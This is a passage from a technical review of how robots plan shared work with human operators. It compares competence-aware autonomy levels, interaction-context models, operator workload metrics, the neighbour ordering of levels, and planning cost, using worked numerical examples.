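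These rules don't depend on how busy the operator is, and neither does the choice of objective, which takes account of the robot's abilities, distance and battery charge. A robot may therefore set off for a rock that needs the operator's help while the operator is steering another robot.

Oberacker and colleagues tested the system for 40 minutes in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. Four robots took part, after water damage had put a fifth out of action. They used two measures from Richter, Oberacker and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators for Multi-Robot Lunar and Planetary Field Tests*. Operator workload is the share of the mission that the operator spends interacting with the robots, and it came to 78.2%. The autonomy ratio was 86%. Its formula is

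$$1-\frac{IE}{IE+NT}$$

where IE is the time the operator spends steering or troubleshooting robots and NT is the time the robots work or plan by themselves.

A team of four robots can be 86% autonomous while its one operator is busy 78% of the time, because the operator's work is spread across the robots and monitoring doesn't lower the autonomy ratio. The operator spent 31.4% of the mission steering, 19.5% troubleshooting and 27.3% monitoring. Steering and troubleshooting add up to 50.9% of the operator's time, or about 13% for each robot. If the operator steered one robot after another without a break, the ratio would still be 75%, as long as the other three kept working.

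The ratio also includes planning as autonomous work, although Oberacker and colleagues count the same planning as downtime when they measure how much the robots got done. The workload figure is a better measure of the burden on a person than the ratio.

Some of that workload was bad luck. The missing robot was the one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand, and another robot needed a lot of steering because of a software fault. Oberacker and colleagues still consider 78% too high for long missions. They suggest a queue that sorts the operator's tasks automatically and a second person to steer.

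A queue can only sort requests the robots have already made. A planner whose state included the operator's workload could prevent some requests, for example by sending a robot to explore until the operator was free. But planning for a whole team this way is slow. When Costen and colleagues solved the joint problem for three robots and one human, each decision took over three hours, whereas MOSAIC's rules give an answer at once.

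### One distracted operator, modelled both ways

A small invented problem allows a direct comparison. A robot has driven alone to the laboratory door and may open it only after a remote operator confirms. The operator is distracted half the time, but does not switch between distracted and attentive while the robot is at the door. Each request takes a minute. An attentive operator confirms with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Otherwise the request goes unanswered. The robot can also take a 3-minute detour that needs no confirmation.

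With the four standard levels, the state is the robot's place and its last level. The designer has to add a signal for silence. The robot doesn't know whether the operator is distracted, but its last level shows whether it has just asked. On arrival, its last level is unsupervised, and a request succeeds 55% of the time. After an unanswered request, its last level is verified, and another request succeeds only 28% of the time, because the operator is probably distracted. The best plan is to ask once and take the detour if the request fails. This plan takes 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.35 minutes on average.

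With an interaction context, the state includes the operator's attention. If the operator is attentive, the robot keeps asking until they confirm, which takes 1.1 minutes, and it takes the detour immediately if the operator is distracted. The average time is 2.06 minutes.

| | Four levels | Interaction context |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded at each place | Last level: 4 values | Initiative, attention, and normal or recovery: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 values |
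| States for 100 places | 400 | 800 |
| Chance of an answer | One for each last level | One for each attention state |
| Also needed | A signal for silence | A measurement of attention, and a model of how it changes |
| Limits on the robot | Permitted levels for each action and place | Valid joint actions for each context |
| Average time | 2.35 minutes | 2.06 minutes |

The context saves 17 seconds per visit, but only if the robot can tell whether the operator is distracted. If its sensor is wrong on one visit in five, a robot that trusts the sensor takes unnecessary detours and keeps asking distracted operators, and its average time rises to 2.44 minutes. The four-level plan is faster once the sensor is wrong more than about 15% of the time.

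The saving comes from recording attention, not from giving up levels. A competence-aware system that combines its four levels with two attention states also has 800 states and finds the same plan. Mahmud and colleagues' contextual version is designed for such additions. *From Proposal to Execution* pairs level with attention, which also gives 800 states if it uses four levels.

Shekhar and colleagues' main argument for their framework is reuse. A designer writes the rule for advice once, and it applies wherever advice is the outcome, while an unstructured MDP might need a separate entry for every state and joint action. A competence-aware system already has this benefit, because its transition rule has one line for each level. Changing the line for verified autonomy changes every request the robot might make.

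### What a list is good for

Some people who work with automation have given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that had defined strict levels for their pilots. Several dropped the levels after trying them, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

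The airlines' problem is less serious for a competence-aware system, because its levels don't have to follow a single order. The designer could list every combination of features as a level, but four on/off features would make 16 levels and give the planner 256 times as many state-action pairs as the domain model.

Jamieson and Skraaning also found little evidence that the level of automation predicts how well people perform. They looked at their own experiment with nuclear plant operators and at the only four studies, out of 18 in an earlier meta-analysis, whose participants weren't students. A competence-aware system doesn't need such predictions for its feedback profile, because it learns how its own operator responds at each level. But the designer still sets the human cost of each level, such as 1 for watching and 10 for taking over, and these results are a reason to measure that cost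 before relying on it.

The researcher David Kaber defends levels as "handy" and points out that SAE adopted them for cars. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the 2016 SAE scale is simple partly because it excludes features such as automatic emergency braking.

Levels are also useful for setting limits on a machine. According to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider varying levels of autonomy when they assess risks. The regulation doesn't require a particular list, but a list makes a limit easy to state and check. To confirm that a robot may never open the laboratory door unsupervised, an inspector only has to look at the permitted levels for that door. With the eight contexts in the example instead, the inspector would have to check that none lets the robot act alone there.

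The same goes for the person who grants permissions. Most people can say whether a robot may open a door while they watch, but it is much harder to say in advance what it may do when it has the initiative, the operator is distracted and the last request failed. A permission can still depend on the operator's attention where that matters most. In the competence-aware patent, for example, the car checks that somebody is watching before it acts under supervision.

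## What the formulations share and what they assume about the domain

All the main models for planning shared work between robots and people extend the task state with information about the person or about who is in charge. They differ in what they add and in what the planner can then decide.

| Formulation | State | Decision | Model of the human | Human cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
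| Basich and colleagues | Situation and last level | Action and level | Learned probability of each response | Set for each level | Simulations; overrides by two safety drivers |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Also the operators' conditions | Action and level | Responses differ by operator and condition | Can differ by condition | Proofs that the base guarantees carry over |
| Wray and colleagues | Intersection and who is driving; hidden driver condition during a handover | Road and next driver; messages | Chance that a handover succeeds | Annoyance from messages | Planning on road data from ten cities |
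| Costen and colleagues, several operators | Surroundings and hidden operator conditions | Who takes control | Success rates for each condition | None | Simulated drone; game played by programs |
| Costen and colleagues, several robots | Each robot's situation and the human's hidden ability | Each robot's action and who gets help | Success rates that depend on ability | Penalty for each use | Simulated robot teams |
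| Shekhar and colleagues | Task and interaction context | Joint action of robot and human | Initiative and attention | Effect on later engagement | Proofs and a simulated grid, both in the later *From Proposal to Execution* |

In all six formulations, the planner divides the work. According to *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot, its supervisor or either of them may start a change in the level of autonomy, and in that paper's experiments the supervisor does. In a competence-aware system, the person can override the robot, but only for the current action, and the planner chooses a level again at the next step. If a driver takes the wheel in a snowstorm and wants to keep it until the snow stops, the designer has to add a signal for that and a marker in the state.

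According to the same paper, the right level of autonomy can depend on the data link between the supervisor and the robot. A competence-aware system can represent this if its state records whether there is radio contact and if κ, the set of permitted levels, excludes remote supervision in states without contact. But if contact drops while the robot is pushing a door, nobody can intervene, even though the state still records the push as supervised.

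### Changing level without delay

Because states are in S × L and actions are in A × L, the robot can use any permitted level of autonomy at any step, whatever level it used before. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a transfer of control can take an indefinite time and depend on the communication interface, but they leave this out to concentrate on the levels.

Giving the robot more autonomy is often nearly instant, but taking control back can be much slower. A supervisor standing at a door can walk away, and the robot's next push is unsupervised. But suppose a car is driving itself at 50 km/h towards roadworks that it can't handle, and the driver, who is reading, needs 10 seconds to get ready to take over. If the plan switches to no autonomy at the start of the roadworks, the car travels another 139 metres before the driver has control.

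A designer can include the delay in μ, the cost of autonomy. Because μ depends on the previous level, this cost can apply only when the driver was not already watching. The planner will then avoid unnecessary handovers, but it will still predict that the driver is steering at the start of the roadworks. For the planner to start the handover early enough, the state must include a countdown. With one-second steps, the countdown takes up to eleven values, from ten seconds to zero, which multiplies the number of states by up to eleven. Wray and colleagues keep the countdown in a separate handover model, so the route planner uses only the probability that the handover will succeed.

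### The same skill at every level

In the standard transition rule, the level of autonomy determines who acts and who may interrupt. It doesn't change how well the robot's action works, because the rule uses the same probabilities T whenever the robot acts. This is reasonable for a robot that pushes a door with the same arm and software whether or not somebody is watching.

But a level is a set of constraints on how the robot may carry out an action, and some constraints affect the result. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy lobby and may go at full speed only under supervision. Each step costs 1 minute of the robot's time, and watching costs the equivalent of another half minute. At full speed, the robot reaches the far side with probability 0.5 at each step, and at half speed with probability 0.25. If the person never needs to intervene, the expected costs are:

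| | Steps on average | Cost per step | Actual cost | Predicted cost if T assumes full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsupervised | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With one T for both levels, the planner sends the robot across alone, although supervision has the lower cost.

The sensing example that Basich and colleagues use for μ could break this assumption. More detailed sensing uses more battery charge, but it would presumably also prevent some mistakes. If the designer counts the extra battery use in μ but leaves T unchanged, the model omits the benefit of better sensing.

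The general definition can fix this because its actions include the level of autonomy, so each level can have its own probabilities. The 2020 paper by Basich and colleagues also allows this. Using separate probabilities requires measuring how well the robot works at each level.

### A correct model wherever the robot may act alone

Basich and colleagues assume that T is accurate enough wherever the person would permit the robot to act autonomously. They also assume that the person understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform. Under these assumptions, the robot can learn about the person without revising its model of the physical world.

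T does not have to be right everywhere. Suppose the model gives a robot a 99% chance of crossing an icy pavement safely, when the true chance is 70%. If the person never lets the robot cross the ice by itself, the planner uses τ, which describes what happens when the person takes control, instead of the 99% figure.

The assumption fails when the robot changes after getting permission. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, point out that people can find it hard to understand what a robot can do when it has worn or is working outside the conditions in which it was validated. Suppose a worn arm lowers a robot's chance of opening a door from 0.9 to 0.5. Getting through then takes 2 minutes on average instead of 1.1, so a detour of 1.5 minutes would be faster. The robot keeps pushing the door because it updates only λ and τ, its estimates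 of the person's responses and of what the person does when in control. The person may not notice the change either, because the robot has permission to work unwatched.

The problem would show up in the robot's record. If the door still opened nine times in ten, five or more failures in ten attempts would happen only about once in 600 sets of ten. A designer could have the robot check its results against T in this way and ask for supervision when they don't match.

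Rabiee and colleagues expect such errors. They argue that robots in long-term use must predict unexpected failures, and that model-based planning can handle only the sources of failure that somebody has listed. Their method, which predicts failures from what the robot sees, would also help where a person has given permission too generously.

The same problem can arise when a robot later adds features to its state. If the robot learns to distinguish light doors from heavy ones because the person answers differently for each, it recalculates λ and τ for each kind of door but keeps the old T for both. This does no harm if the person never lets it open heavy doors. If the person does let it, and the robot is worse at opening them, T should also differ between the two kinds. Basich and colleagues suggest using the newly found feature as a clue to what the model is missing, and correcting the probabilities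 through a software update.

### Responses that follow a fixed pattern

λ depends only on the current state, the action, its level and the last level. The proofs also require it to stay fixed. A published rule comes close to meeting both conditions. If a hospital tells its staff to approve a crossing whenever the corridor is empty, the answer depends on the corridor, and it will be the same next month.

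Trust that grows with experience breaks the second condition for a while. Even if the responses eventually settle, as Basich and colleagues expect, early mistakes can affect a robot for a long time. Suppose a person objects to 30 of a robot's first 50 actions at a crossing and to 10% of its actions after that. If the robot estimates the objection rate by counting all responses equally, it needs 450 more responses before its estimate falls to 15%, the limit for unsupervised autonomy in the Amherst experiment. That takes five months at three crossings a day.

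A robot that used only the latest 50 responses would discard the early objections after 50 more responses, but its estimate would keep fluctuating. With a true objection rate of 10%, there is about a one in eight chance that at least eight of the last 50 responses are objections, which would put the estimate above 15% again. In 2022, Basich and colleagues represented λ with random forests, which predict a response by combining many decision trees. These can generalise from one crossing to another, but they have the same lag if old and new responses count equally.

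Some responses never settle in the required sense. For example, a person may watch closely for a week after every accident and then relax. The long-run average response is stable, but it is wrong both just after an accident and long after one. Recording recent accidents in the state would fix this, much as recording the operator's condition deals with fatigue.

### Treating "unknown" as a state

The planner also assumes that the robot always knows its state. This is nearly true of a robot that has a map and only needs to detect whether the door in front of it is open. It seems false for a car behind a parked truck, which can't see the oncoming lane. In the 2022 overtaking experiment, Basich and colleagues keep the problem fully observed by making "unknown" one of the possible positions of the oncoming vehicle, since the car always knows when its view is blocked.

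This works if the car has no information about the hidden lane beyond the usual amount of traffic, but it works less well after the car has looked. Suppose the car sees a vehicle approaching and then a bus blocks the view. The position becomes "unknown" again, so the planner predicts the same chance of traffic as if the car had never looked. The mistake has little effect here because another look takes only one extra step.

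Leaving past observations out of the state can have a larger effect when checking again takes a lot of time or effort. For example, a delivery robot might find a side door locked and drive to the main entrance. If its state lists every door out of sight as "unknown", the state no longer records that the side door is locked. The planner may then send the robot back, and it could go back and forth between the doors forever. To prevent this, the state has to include the robot's last observation of each door or, if doors can change in the meantime, a probability that each is open. With such probabilities, the problem is partially observable, which raises the difficulties that Basich and colleagues identified with attributing feedback and defining competence.

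### Which levels are neighbours

A robot that uses gated exploration can ask for a new level only if it neighbours one that it may already use. The neighbours depend on the order of the levels. For 2022, Basich and colleagues define that order by cost:

$$l_i \le l_j \iff V^{l_i}(s_0) \le V^{l_j}(s_0)\ \text{ for every task } (s_0, G)$$

Here Vˡ is the expected cost of the best plan that uses level l throughout. Two levels are neighbours if one ranks above the other and no third level ranks between them.

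The comparison must hold for every task, which is a strict requirement. For example, a building might have three doors. The costs for the first two follow from the laboratory door example, with unsupervised work allowed. The third is a glass door that an unsupervised robot often breaks, and its costs are invented.

| Door | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
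| The person never objects | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| The person always objects | 4.0 | Never gets through | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Glass door | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

At the two doors other than the glass door, unsupervised autonomy has the lowest cost, and supervised autonomy has a lower cost than verified autonomy, in which the robot asks first. These three levels therefore have a clear order. No autonomy can't be ranked against supervised or verified autonomy, because it has a higher cost than both at the first door and a lower cost than both at the second.

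The no-autonomy level can therefore be ranked only against unsupervised autonomy, so the two are neighbours. If a robot starts with only the no-autonomy level permitted, the first new level it can request is unsupervised autonomy, where it acts alone. A designer who wanted permissions to grow gradually, from asking first to supervision and then to acting alone, would get a robot that skips both intermediate levels.

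Adding the glass door creates the opposite problem. Unsupervised autonomy now has the highest cost at one door and the lowest at the others, so it can't be ranked against any other level and has no neighbours. Verified and supervised autonomy are the only neighbours left. A robot that starts with no autonomy and verified autonomy can gain supervised autonomy, but it can never ask to act alone, even at the door where nobody objects. Because the order covers every task, one dangerous door changes which levels the robot can ask for throughout the building. The proof that the robot eventually uses the best level everywhere doesn't apply, because it requires a chain of neighbouring levels that leads to the best one.

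The printed inequality is also reversed. V is a cost, so the inequality ranks levels with a higher cost higher. At the door where the person never objects, this puts unsupervised autonomy at the bottom and no autonomy at the top. Basich and colleagues describe the intuition that higher levels of autonomy usually have a lower human cost, and they list the levels from no autonomy up to unsupervised autonomy. Reversing the inequality would make it agree with both the intuition and the list.

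The reversal would not change which levels are neighbours, but it matters to a program that moves through them in one direction. A program looking for the next level up from supervision should find unsupervised autonomy, but with the printed order it finds verified autonomy. Basich and colleagues also expect competence to generally be the highest level that the person allows, which in the printed order would be the allowed level with the highest cost.

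A designer can avoid these problems by choosing the neighbours directly. Basich and colleagues arrange their levels in a simple chain, and they mention that other graphs are possible. For example, a direct link from verified to unsupervised autonomy would help when a person refuses to supervise the robot but would let it act alone. The choice of links is a safety decision that can't be made from costs alone. The 2022 experiments hardly tested this part of the model, because unsupervised autonomy was the only level missing from κ at the start and the robot never had to move up through several new levels.

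### The size of the planning problem

A domain with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 5,000 state-action pairs. With four levels of autonomy, it has 4,000 states and 20 actions, or 80,000 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of levels because both the state and the action include a level.

The copies of each state are useful only if the person's responses, the costs or the permitted levels depend on the last level the robot used. If none of them do, all four copies have the same value, and the planner can merge them. That leaves 1,000 states and 20 actions, or 20,000 state-action pairs.

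κ reduces the work further by excluding levels. If it permits the same two levels everywhere, only those two can be the last level after the first step, so the planner needs 2,000 states and 10 actions:

| Levels permitted everywhere | State-action pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 45,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 |

Planning therefore gets harder as the robot gains permissions. In most buildings, κ would vary from place to place. If 930 of the 1,000 states are open floor, where κ permits only unsupervised autonomy, and κ permits all four levels in the other 70, there are at most 24,200 pairs.

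An ordinary computer can work through 80,000 pairs quickly, but extra features multiply the number. In the route-planning experiment, the car could add up to six features to its state. Five had two possible values: whether there was a vehicle behind the car, whether there was one to its left, whether there was one to its right, whether the car had been waiting, and whether it was day or night. The sixth was the weather, which had three. Together the features have 2⁵ × 3 = 96 combinations, so including all six in a problem with 80,000 pairs would give about 7.7 million. Basich and colleagues therefore add a feature only when it helps to predict the person's responses.

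LRTDP (labelled real-time dynamic programming), the heuristic search algorithm from the 2022 experiments, avoids part of this work. It simulates trips from the starting state and recomputes the estimated cost only at the states it reaches, so a robot on its way to the library may never need an estimate for the chemistry building. At each state, it takes the action and level that currently look best. When the estimates for a state and everything the current plan can reach from it have almost stopped changing, it labels the state as solved and doesn't need to explore it again. It finishes when the starting state has this label.

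LRTDP is sure to find the best plan only if its initial cost estimates are never too high. Zero is always safe, but it doesn't guide the search. The cost of the best plan without human help can be far too high. If a robot can't open a pull door, for example, its cost without help is infinite, even though a person can open the door in a few minutes. The search might then rule out the best route.

A safer estimate assumes that every action turns out as it does for the robot or for the person, whichever is better, and leaves out the costs of autonomy and human effort. This simpler problem has 10,000 pairs in the example, and its cost is never higher than the true cost. The estimate doesn't use λ, so it remains valid as the robot learns how often the person objects. The robot can't always reuse the costs from its last plan, because they may be too high if the person objects less often than expected.

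Planning with hidden conditions can require much more computation. For the drone with four waypoints and an operator who might be tired, Costen and colleagues ran their planning algorithm for three million trials. They could solve the versions without hidden conditions exactly by value iteration.

### Simulated people and assigned costs

In the main planning experiments with competence-aware systems, programs with fixed rules took the place of people. Basich and colleagues also chose the costs representing human effort without measuring anyone's effort.

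Competence depends on the person's true response probabilities, which nobody knows for a real person. In a simulation, the experimenter sets those probabilities and can check exactly how often the robot uses the best level. If the robot failed to learn a simple rule from a simulated person, we would have little reason to expect it to succeed with a real one. The experimenter can also compare algorithms under identical conditions and measure how many responses each needs. The results on the campus and in Amherst are good evidence that the learning method works when its assumptions hold.

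The simulations are weak evidence that the assumptions hold for real people. The simulated people considered features the designers had chosen, and their random errors were independent. Real errors may come in clusters, for example when somebody is on the phone. None of the simulated people took too long to answer, and none changed their rules after seeing the robot make a mistake.

The rules also meant that, in the 2022 experiments, verified and supervised autonomy were never the best choice for a car that knew the person perfectly. The experiments show that these levels can help a robot learn, but they could not test whether a robot can recognise a place where it should always be supervised.

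An experiment with assigned costs can test whether the planner finds the best trade-off for those costs, but not whether they match people's actual effort. In the Amherst experiment, where watching cost 1, supervision cost less than handing over only when the person objected less than 90% of the time. If watching had cost 5, that threshold would have been 50%. Repeating an experiment with several sets of costs would at least show which conclusions depend on them.

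The other formulations have similar gaps. In the Angry Birds test, two programs stood in for a human, and Costen and colleagues built the planner's models of them from 150 recorded games by each. Unlike a person, the programs could not get tired, bored or annoyed. For a real drone, Costen and colleagues propose building the models from performance data gathered while the system runs.

Israelsen and colleagues' online test with a simulated truck shows that experiments with people are feasible. A similar test could compare a competence-aware system with a robot that always asks first, measuring how many minutes each participant spends helping and how well they do at another task in the meantime. It could also check how accurately λ predicts responses the robot hasn't seen.

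Such a test would need many responses from each person. To be 95% confident that someone overrides an action less than 5% of the time, the robot has to perform it 59 times in a row under that person's supervision without being overridden, assuming that the occasions are independent. At two supervised crossings a day, that takes a month for one kind of crossing. A robot can learn faster by combining data from similar crossings, but only if the person also regards them as similar.
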